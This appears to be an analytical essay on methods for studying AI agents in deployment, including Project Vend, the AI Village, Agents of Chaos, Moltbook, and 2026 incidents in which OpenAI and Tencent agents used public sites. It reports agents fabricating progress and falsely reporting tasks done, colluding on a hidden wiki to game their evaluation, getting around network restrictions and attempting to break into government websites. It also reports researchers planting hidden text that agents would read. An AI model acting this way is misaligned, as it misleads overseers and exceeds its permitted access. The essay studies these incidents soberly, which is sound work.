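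University researchers also usually need approval from an ethics board, while companies often don't need it for the same intervention. Mollen warns that researchers can take advantage of this by leaving the part that would need consent to a commercial partner. He discusses both legal requirements and voluntary measures, such as ethics training and independent advice. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in real settings, including informed consent and a registered plan. Legal rules can become a formality, and voluntary measures offer little protection when a company ignores them.

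The best known dispute over such research began in April 2025, when the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some of the comments claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor, and some used a model's guesses about the other person's age, gender and politics, based on their earlier posts. The university's ethics committee had reviewed and approved the project beforehand.

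The researchers argued that the subject was important and that people who knew about the AI would have reacted differently. They said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. Both main arguments have some merit, since anyone planning a covert influence campaign would not ask for consent, and a study of volunteers who expect AI comments may not show how well such a campaign would work. According to their draft, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

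But that comparison was with ordinary comments by other users, not with a randomly assigned group of human writers, so the most striking result was less certain than the experimental setting suggests. People had come to the forum to discuss their views with other people, sometimes on painful subjects, and the researchers deceived them about whether they were talking to a person. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts copied from the same forum without experimenting on its members. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

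Some hidden tests are more objectionable than others. When a company compares two versions of a chatbot, either of which it could lawfully give to everyone, assigning users at random adds little risk, and forbidding the test would leave the company to release one version without knowing its effects. Requiring consent also weakens the research, as it did in the MIT trial, which used paid participants and assigned topics. These arguments are much weaker when the test involves lying about who is speaking or changing how a chatbot treats people in distress. For those tests, a company could ask users in advance to join a standing panel, tell them that their version may change, and wait until afterwards to tell them when and how it changed.

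## Deployments set up so that researchers can watch

Researchers can also run their own deployment, which gives them full transcripts without relying on a chatbot company or secretly experimenting on its users. They give an agent a job in an office or on the internet, let it work for weeks and observe what it does. They choose the job and the tools, so they have more control than someone who reads logs, but they mostly watch once the agent has started.

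### A shop in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, write notes for later and talk to customers on Slack, the staff's messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, refilled the shelves. The customers and goods were real, but the supply chain was partly staged, because Andon Labs also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

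Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but people easily talked it into discounts. Claudius ran the shop at a loss. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others ordered metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. When someone offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

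A short test would probably have caught the discounts but missed Claudius bringing them back after it had planned to end them. An employee asked why the shop gave staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and later announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. If a test had ended with the announcement, researchers would have recorded that the agent had corrected its mistake.

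The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. According to its notes, it then met with security and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. After telling staff this story, it went back to running the shop.

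Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. Rerunning the model many times from the saved context could have shown whether the episode was likely or a fluke, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention any reruns.

The shop did better in the second phase. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5), revised instructions and better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid for an item. Anthropic also added two agents, a manager called Seymour Cash and Clothius, which made T-shirts and other merchandise. By the end, the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money had become rare.

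It's hard to say which change helped. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. That's plausible, but the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, and Anthropic says the two phases weren't clearly separated. The customers' behavior changed too, because staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. They had got used to the agent they were helping to test, whereas in Mech's fieldwork it was the wolves being studied that got used to him. Anthropic eventually gave Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal so that someone would keep trying to trick it.

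Judgments of the manager agent, Seymour Cash, can depend heavily on which results the researchers count. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business improved despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same model, which may be why they had similar weaknesses. Staff sometimes found that the two had been messaging all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer prompts largely stopped these exchanges.

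Andon Labs has since moved on to bigger businesses. Its agent Luna has run a boutique in San Francisco since 10 April 2026. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, and *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that the shop has been struggling. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of another agent, which ordered 120 eggs for a Stockholm café that had no stove. The baristas put the agent's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. These stories are real observations, but people retell the funny ones, and the stories don't show how many sensible orders the agent placed in the same week. Some customers presumably also come because an AI runs the place.

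### Memory and habits in the AI Village

Claudius worked mostly alone in the first phase, but the agents in the AI Village work as a group. The charity AI Digest has let them work together in public every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and access to a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers the first nine months, when 19 models from five developers worked on 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each, such as raising money for charity, selling merchandise and finding readers for a blog.

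The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. By 2026 it had more than 15 working four hours a day, according to Binksmith in *How the AI Village works*. The staff usually set a new goal each Monday and send perhaps one to four more messages during the week, mostly to fix technical problems or bring agents back to the goal. They also decide whether an agent may contact a stranger, a step they added after agents kept overestimating how welcome their messages would be. In two projects in 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims, for instance about partnerships with charities. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

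Anyone can watch the Village live and read the chat, the agents' memories and a version of their reasoning, and researchers can download over a year of transcripts. The record is so large that Binksmith says even the staff miss a great deal.

The Village differs from a long series of short tests because its agents keep memories. A model can take in only so much text, so after every 40 actions the software encourages the agent to write down what to keep. The agent then continues with only its instructions, these notes and the latest events in its context. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. After three months, an agent's memory is therefore the product of many summaries, each of which could introduce an error that later ones preserve.

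Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traces one such error. The Google agent Gemini 3.1 was avoiding a long list of discussion threads on the grounds that reading them would cause "context collapse within the simulation". The staff found a sensible origin for this in its older notes. The agent had seen that agents in those threads were only talking to themselves in circles, and had marked the threads so as not to join in. The idea that reading them was dangerous appeared when it compressed its notes. A researcher who saw only the final version could easily have mistaken this idea for a fear that the model brings to every task.

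Habits formed in a similar way. During a competition to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its memory that the website was full of errors, though it was mostly clicking in the wrong place. Because of these notes, it treated its next misclick as another bug. It spent two weeks like this and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, whose summary was written by another model and may contain mistakes, describes hundreds of nearly identical messages from the agent announcing that it would wait. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would develop the same habit. Observers can't tell from the Village, which has only one copy with one memory.

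Errors also spread from one agent to another. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event. The list didn't exist, but the other agents accepted the claim, and the group lost more than eight hours. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, an essay by two regular viewers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes a slower case in which Claude agents gradually adopted the Gemini agents' complaints about bugs and stopped attempting tasks they could have done. Kozobarich and Horwitz call themselves enthusiasts and chose to write about the most dramatic agents, so their essay describes the pattern better than it shows how common it was. Tekofsky independently reports that Gemini's complaints made other agents doubt their computers.

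The agents' memories were also sometimes wrong about what people had done. After a staff member said that the supposed bugs were user error, Gemini 3 Pro asked a volunteer to reproduce them, and the volunteer couldn't. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, the agent then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the staff member.

AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate fabrication and found 64 cases, about 0.06 percent, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did. The true figure is probably higher, because agents also made false claims without mentioning a plan to do so. The summaries also may not faithfully reflect the agents' reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes the ones for Gemini, since some of them open with a remark about which model the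 writer has to pretend to be.

Agents still show evaluation awareness after long exposure to the real internet. Tekofsky reports that early in 2025 agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person, while later ones more often assumed that they were in training or a test. On the last day of the year, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning gave the correct date and added "in this simulation". Its emails and blog posts were still reaching real people, so even in a live deployment, some of the recorded behaviour may be how the model acts when it believes it is being tested.

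### Twenty researchers and six agents

The Village's staff try not to disturb the agents, but for *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited people to try to break theirs. In February 2026 they ran six agents on isolated virtual machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to memory files, tools and messaging services. Each agent had an owner and could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands on its machine without the usual restrictions, and edit its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and looked for weaknesses, while the team kept the chats and session logs.

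The result was eleven case studies of failures, along with some unsuccessful attempts to cause them. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away private information, damaged the systems they ran on and picked up unsafe practices from one another. In several cases they reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

In one of those cases, a researcher who was not the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it offered to reset the whole mail setup on its machine. It checked twice that the researcher agreed, carried out the reset and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had cut off Ash's access to the mail but had not deleted the email, which the owner then found in the mailbox on the provider's website.

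Agents in the other two deployments also gave false accounts of their work. Claudius had notes of a meeting that never happened, and in the Village Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them. These agents used different models and software, so one badly built setup is unlikely to have caused the problem. An agent's messages and memory are therefore poor evidence of what it did, and researchers have to check the mailbox, the files or the bank balance.

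Even with full access, the team at first misread one of its observations. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange of messages, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. The team later learned that a person had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages. The team then tried to produce a loop on purpose. A researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages, and they went on for about an hour before stopping by themselves. They also designed a protocol for coordinating their work, without being asked to.

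Shapira and colleagues didn't try to estimate how often agents fail, and couldn't have, because the participants were looking for failures and the setup went against OpenClaw's own advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. But one clear case is enough to show that a weakness exists, whereas ruling it out would take a great deal of evidence.

The study also provides less evidence about independent behaviour than its setting might suggest, because people initiated most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw wakes each agent every half hour to check whether anything needs doing, and an agent can schedule tasks for itself, but these agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when, as in Ash's case, the owner had told the agent to act autonomously.

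### The problem of single runs

All of these deployments happened once. A single run can mislead, as the one odd agent among the thirteen in Cloos and colleagues' island study would have done on its own. The usual estimate of how much results vary,

s² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1),

becomes 0/0 when n is 1. One run of a model says nothing about how much a second run would differ. When Tekofsky reports that Claude agents led on nearly every goal, some of that lead may come from what happened to particular agents early on. It appeared across many goals and several Claude models, though, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

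Adding agents to the same deployment helps less than it seems to, because they influence one another. If the correlation between any two agents' results is ρ, then n agents give about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fifteen agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Larger deployments have the same problem. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a four-week trial in which 239 agents acted for people in one community and helped to allocate shared funds. With a correlation of only 0.1, those 239 agents would be worth about 10. To learn how such communities usually turn out, researchers would need more communities.

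AI Digest has run some comparisons within the Village. It ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with different software for four months and noticed no major difference in competence. It repeated a gaming competition without the shared chat and found that the agents stuck with the first game they tried, whereas in the original they copied one another's choices. It also gave a few of the goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. These checks are informal, but they address the right question, and the gaming result is fairly good evidence that the chat caused the copying.

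For the Village's first anniversary, AI Digest repeated its original goal of raising money for charity. The agents had raised about $2,000 in 2025, while newer and much more capable agents raised $510 in April 2026. AI Digest had tried to make the two attempts similar by planning for a comparable number of working hours and keeping most of the agents out of the second attempt, because the first had involved only four.

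Tekofsky attributes the difference mainly to the audience. Most of the money in 2025 came from people who were following along, and at that time viewers could join the chat, help the agents when they got stuck and send them on errands. By 2026 the chat was closed to viewers and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week interacting with other agents online, and they aimed most of their promotion at AI systems, which presumably have little money to donate. The comparison is worthless as a measure of progress in AI, as Tekofsky more or less says, but it shows how much of an agent's apparent success can come from the people around it.

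The project's two accounts disagree about when the chat closed, which matters for judging which achievements were the agents' own. Binksmith writes that viewers could post from April to August 2025. Tekofsky writes that the staff closed the chat partway through the merchandise competition, which began by June, and that the agents worked without people in the chat from July. Researchers with the transcripts could determine which account is correct.

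Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment, meaning that it resembles anthropology in a real village. Its organizers don't assign anything at random, so it is closer to a field study in which they take an unusually active part.

Nobody can repeat a run like this exactly, so readers depend on the organisers' account, and the organisers' interests matter. AI Digest has at least released its transcripts. Emergence World, a simulation populated by agents, comes from a company that sells the platform it runs on, so striking results can help the company sell its product. Counts of what agents did in such a simulation deserve little weight unless they match the company's own account and, preferably, its logs.

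### Human prompting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site modelled on Reddit where the accounts are supposed to belong to AI agents, seemed to offer the large number of agents that the other deployments lacked. Shapira and colleagues cite 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in early 2026. Meta bought it on 10 March. Researchers hadn't set it up, but they could download nearly everything on it.

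Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Only 3.3 percent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 percent on sites for people, and nearly two thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared over 3 million Moltbook posts with Reddit and also found that the agents mostly broadcast, while people more often replied to each other. Because the two studies agree, the pattern itself is fairly secure.

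It's much less clear whose behaviour the pattern describes. An agent's owner can tell it what to post, or write its personality and aims into a file that it reads every time it starts up. The site's operators also influence what agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they carry out. Upvotes that agents cast because of that step show researchers the effect of the checklist.

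One post by Ash, the agent that reset its owner's email, has a known origin. The day after the incident, the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash's post on Moltbook presented the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests even from authority figures. Someone who downloaded the site's data could read Ash's version of the reset and would see an agent declaring its independence, but they would have no reliable way of knowing that its owner had asked for the post.

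*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate agents' own activity from human prompting, partly by looking at the timing of posts. Many of the agents wake up on a fixed schedule, for example every four hours, and so post at fairly regular intervals. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. A simple measure of irregularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean,

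CV = s / x̄.

An agent with gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.02. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 9, 1 and 5.5 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1, so somebody was probably prompting it.

Timing can reveal an owner who intervenes from day to day, but not one who wrote "found a religion" into the agent's instructions and then left it alone. That agent would post about its religion on a regular four-hour schedule. An agent with several scheduled tasks, or one whose computer keeps restarting, could also look irregular without any human prompting. *The Moltbook Illusion* therefore combines timing with other signals.

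The most famous posts on Moltbook, in which agents appeared to discuss their consciousness, start religions and turn against humanity, are weak evidence of what agents do on their own. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of malicious behaviour on the site, cites Li (2026), who argues that humans directed these trends. Human direction should be the default assumption for any one of these posts, because an owner can easily order one and they attracted so much attention.

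Other researchers have been less careful about who was posting. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes the network it collected from as populated exclusively by autonomous agents, but it also reports a modest rise in posts between 5:00 and 14:00 UTC and attributes this to the time zones of the people who start the agents' sessions. About 64 percent of the archive's posts relate to cryptocurrency, which also seems to reflect the interests of owners more than those of language models. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious. Its busiest account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, over 400 times a day, which suggests automation, but the study says it didn't verify that every account was non-human.

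A single agent can also dominate a small site. During the 2026 fundraiser, Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a 37-writer blogging platform for agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. An average over those comments would almost entirely reflect how Claude Opus wrote during the fundraiser, rather than how agents generally talk to each other.

Researchers can solve part of the problem by deploying their own agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did this on Moltbook with agents that differed in personality, underlying model and operating rules. One agent had a rule to act on its own judgment without waiting for human input, and another had a rule to keep no memory between sessions. The researchers know every instruction their agents received, so they can compare one version with another. They still don't know who runs the accounts that reply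 to their agents, and some of the replies may come from people.

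## Incidents and traces found on the public internet

Much of what people know about odd behaviour in language models comes from cases that nobody planned to study. A user publishes a disturbing conversation, or a volunteer finds pages of text that no person seems to have written. Like the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, such a case can prove that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because people rarely report ordinary conversations.

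An early example came in February 2023, when Microsoft added a chatbot, internally code-named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. During a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Roose published the transcript, and other users posted exchanges in which the chatbot had insulted or threatened them. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It limited each chat to five turns. The transcript showed that a released product could behave like this, but not how many other long conversations had gone the same way. Roose had also asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", which may have contributed to its behavior.

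Roose knew whose chatbot he was talking to, but agents on the open internet often leave only text behind. Investigators then have to work out who ran them before they can say anything about a particular model.

### A message board on an old wiki

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. Four researchers then searched the internet for other signs of agents, without a particular site in mind. Willison (2026) quotes their account in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The researchers asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, for kinds of websites that agents might be able to write on, then used a script to prompt it for examples of each kind. One of the resulting lists included a type of old wiki software.

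On 4 September 2026, Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on the website collusion.wiki. Their search had led them to the DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the past decade. They reported about 18,000 posts by agents and released most of the data so that others could check their interpretation.

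The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, about 43 minutes of "downtime", and then only about a minute for the next question. OpenAI had let the agents read the internet but not write to it. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a place to leave answers was very useful. They asked one another for results, tried to find out which questions would come next, and shared ways around their restrictions. Von Arx and colleagues call this collusion, meaning that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend.

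The first posts, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. On 16 June the agents began to address each other directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, at the peak the agents created about 400 pages a day and the wiki's administrator deleted around 100. The agents nearly stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

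These 18,000 posts show in detail how one group of agents behaved on one kind of task. Because the agents read and copied each other's posts, the posts are not independent observations, and together they are closer to a single case as evidence about agents in general.

The researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki. OpenAI holds the agents' chains of thought, which would be much better evidence of their motives and strategy. The researchers also don't know whether the task was part of training or a test. The posts are only claims, as was Ash's report that it had deleted the email. For example, on 20 June one agent posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed to have used it successfully.

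### Working out who ran the agents

Many of the agents gave themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Gulf News reports that around half of the names seemed to refer to OpenAI. The dates in the names can't be used to date the posts, because each agent had apparently been given a different, randomly chosen date as the current day.

The name an agent gives itself is weak evidence, since any model can call itself anything. Von Arx and colleagues therefore also checked internet addresses, which the wiki logs publicly. About 98.5 percent of the agents' edits to the wiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses heavily. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received visits from addresses belonging to ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages.

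This evidence points to OpenAI's models, but an outside customer could also have run those models on rented Azure machines. Call the explanation that OpenAI ran the agents itself A, and the explanation that a customer did so B. A clue E changes the odds between them according to

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Azure addresses are about equally likely under A and B, so the first bracket is close to 1 and this clue hardly changes the odds, although it counts against Google, for example. Other clues were better for separating A from B. More than 3,700 names appeared over six weeks, which would have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. Nobody had published the tasks as a benchmark, and the agents attempted things that OpenAI's safeguards for outside customers would probably have blocked.

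On 21 June people began visiting the agents' pages from 13 IP addresses registered to OpenAI in San Francisco, and the agents stopped the next day. If such visits were five times as likely under A as under B, they would change even odds to 5 to 1 in favour of A. They wouldn't prove A, because OpenAI might also look into misuse by a customer, and the agents might have stopped because their run had ended. The ratios for several clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. The names the agents chose and what they said about themselves may not be, since a single line in their instructions could account for both.

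The authors first wrote in their report that OpenAI "found out" about the activity, and later changed this to say that OpenAI employees did. The small change is justified because visits from an office show that somebody there opened the pages, but don't show that the company knew.

Reuters first reported the story and had other evidence about what the company knew. Willison quotes its report that, according to two unnamed people, OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Four unnamed people also said that efforts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report on it. A few days later, as Clark, in *Import AI 472*, notes, it acknowledged the "wiki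 incident" and said it was working on rules for when to share such cases. (Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.)

So the outside researchers had attributed the agents to the right company. That is encouraging for the method, but usually only the company can check an attribution, so wrong ones may go unnoticed when it stays silent.

### Different counts of the same activity

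News reports give different numbers for the wiki case, mostly because the numbers cover different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. TechSpot reported both the 18,000 posts and a lower figure for the published dataset.

| Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| About 18,000 posts | The report's headline figure, for agents that used several sites |
| About 17,000 edits | Edits to the DSE wiki that appear to come from agents |
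| More than 15,000 edits | The DSE wiki, in the first news report |
| 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages, under 3,103 names | The published dataset, from 11 May to 2 July, as described in early September |
| About 13,000 edits | The DSE wiki in the week from 16 June |
| Over 3,700 names | Names that agents gave themselves, in the report as it stood in late September |

The wiki stores only edits above a certain length, and some deleted pages can't be recovered. The report also continued to gain sites after publication. These additions probably explain why the early dataset is smaller than the later totals, though they don't account for the exact numbers. None of the figures is a count of agents, because an agent could use several names or share a name with others.

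Volunteers began finding more sites within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to the group Swarmchasers, which found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of only a handful of posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and most of the sites had not been traced to a company.

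By 9 September, six sets of investigators had looked for more sites. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that their counts differed, but that all the investigators the agency spoke to had found more than ten. Reuters couldn't verify every claim. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 sites, Von Arx's group found 23 and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found at least 10. These lists overlap, so adding the counts would include some sites more than once.

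The overlap could in principle be useful. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two investigators find n₁ and n₂ sites and m sites are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

The two searches found 18 and 23 sites. If 12 sites were on both lists (an invented figure), the estimated total would be about 35. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and both mostly looked for text that matched the same German wiki. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate would be too low. Neither list would include agents that used other names or worked on other tasks.

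Matching text is fairly convincing evidence if an identical string appeared on both sites at about the same time, before anybody had published it. Matches that appeared after 4 September are much weaker evidence, because pranksters could copy the agents' style and other agents could repeat phrases they had read in the report.

### Records from a public link scanner

In September 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI systems, used a different kind of trace, the public scan records of urlquery.net. This free service checks whether a web address is safe. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) analysed around 30,000 scans, dated from November 2025 to September 2026, that may have come from agents. The scans include the addresses the agents wanted to reach, so the researchers could often infer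 the task.

Most of the tasks were routine searches for public statistics. In three cases in May and June, agents that could not get the data by ordinary means tried to break into the site that held it. The sites belonged to the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics project Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers saw no evidence that any attempt succeeded. They linked the Data USA and Australian cases to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, tactics and timing matched.

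Cable and colleagues grade their evidence by how confident they are in it. They have fairly strong evidence of agents from 6 March 2026 onwards. They also found bursts of searches for theme park and Thai government statistics in November 2025, but were less sure that these came from the same agents. The tactics became more aggressive between November and June, which they say is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over several training runs but doesn't prove it. OpenAI could also have changed the model, the tasks or the number of agents in that time, and rare tactics would appear more often in a larger number of runs even if each agent behaved as before.

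Public records can also leave out the most serious part of a case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that on 14 June agents tried to register an account with the scanning service, which lets account holders make their scans private. The researchers therefore could not rule out successful attempts hidden from them. The Australian government, however, could check its own systems. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the acting prime minister said an OpenAI model had reached both public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September, nearly three months later.

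A week after their first report, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched a second source, a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* describes two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. The researchers again found no access to non-public information. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how many archives researchers have searched.

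The early cases are also poor evidence that OpenAI's agents were worse than those of other companies, because after the German wiki most investigators were looking for more of OpenAI's agents. In October a volunteer report on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page described agents running on models from MiniMax, Zhipu (the maker of GLM) and xAI that had tried to get past a website's restrictions during benchmark runs, though none is confirmed to have succeeded. Another report on the page lists the model and operator as unknown.

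### Contact with agents on Tencent's servers

Swarmchasers later found agents that were still running. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, these agents tried to get data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba, but most attempts failed. A typical task was to find out which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports more than 2,600 attempts, while The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* gives 2,818.

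In a preliminary report on 4 October, the group linked the agents to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* describes the evidence. The agents sent results to public inboxes, and 15 of the 16 readable ones had been created from Tencent's cloud. One request reached its inbox 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere public, so it must have come from the system that created the inbox. The name of a program that forwarded the traffic began with "hy", which suggested Tencent's Hunyuan models.

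This last clue seems to have been misleading. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) pointed out at the time that anyone can rent Tencent's cloud, that an agent's operator chooses its name, and that no record identified the model. Tencent later acknowledged the agents but said it had been using them to evaluate other companies' models. If that is true, the researchers identified the right operator but the news coverage named the wrong model. A server address can help identify who operates an agent, but not which model it uses.

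The researchers then contacted the agents. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, the researchers had noticed an agent using "fleet", a term they had coined, and concluded that the agents had read their report. They added text to the page that people could not see but a program would read. In it, the researchers gave an inbox where agents could ask for help getting the data, and asked the agents which model they were, what their task was and who operated them.

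Some agents answered, and several said they were Claude running in Anthropic's coding software. The researchers analysed the agents' writing and doubted this. They thought it more likely that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's software, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. A New York Times journalist, whom the group had invited to question the agents, raised a less likely possibility, that the models had trained on text written by Claude.

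An agent can report its task fairly well if the task is in its context, but it has no direct way to inspect its own weights and find out which model it is. It knows its operator only if something in its context reveals the name. One agent told the researchers that Amap had blocked its "Tencent sandbox". The agents had apparently read a report that linked them to Tencent, so this one may have been repeating the researchers' own conclusion rather than confirming it.

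Scans from before the group published anything show agents that the researchers had not influenced. After that, the agents could read about themselves, and some received an offer of help that may have changed how they approached the task. Their replies are closer to an interview with leading questions and a reward for answering. The replies can still suggest things to check, and one containing a detail that the researchers didn't know and could later confirm would be good evidence. To keep the other evidence useful, researchers should save the earlier records separately and publish the exact wording and date of every message. They should also consider the effect on the operator, Tencent, whose evaluation was now testing agents that had talked to strangers about it.

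### Three investigators inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders see some of its records. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company for the assessment.

The three had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages between agents. They could also read the agents' chains of thought, which the wiki researchers lacked. The agents were all meant to work in isolation, but METR (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 had joined the attack through an unsanctioned message board, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was being scored.

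Outsiders could not have calculated that share from public traces, because agents that stay out of an attack leave nothing on the victim's website. It applies to one evaluation that went wrong, so it doesn't show what share of OpenAI's evaluations involve agents attacking anyone.

Inside access also had limits. If all three investigators had worked for all six days, each would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, besides nearly 4,000 messages. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The records were incomplete, and OpenAI redacted some figures before publication, so readers can't check them.

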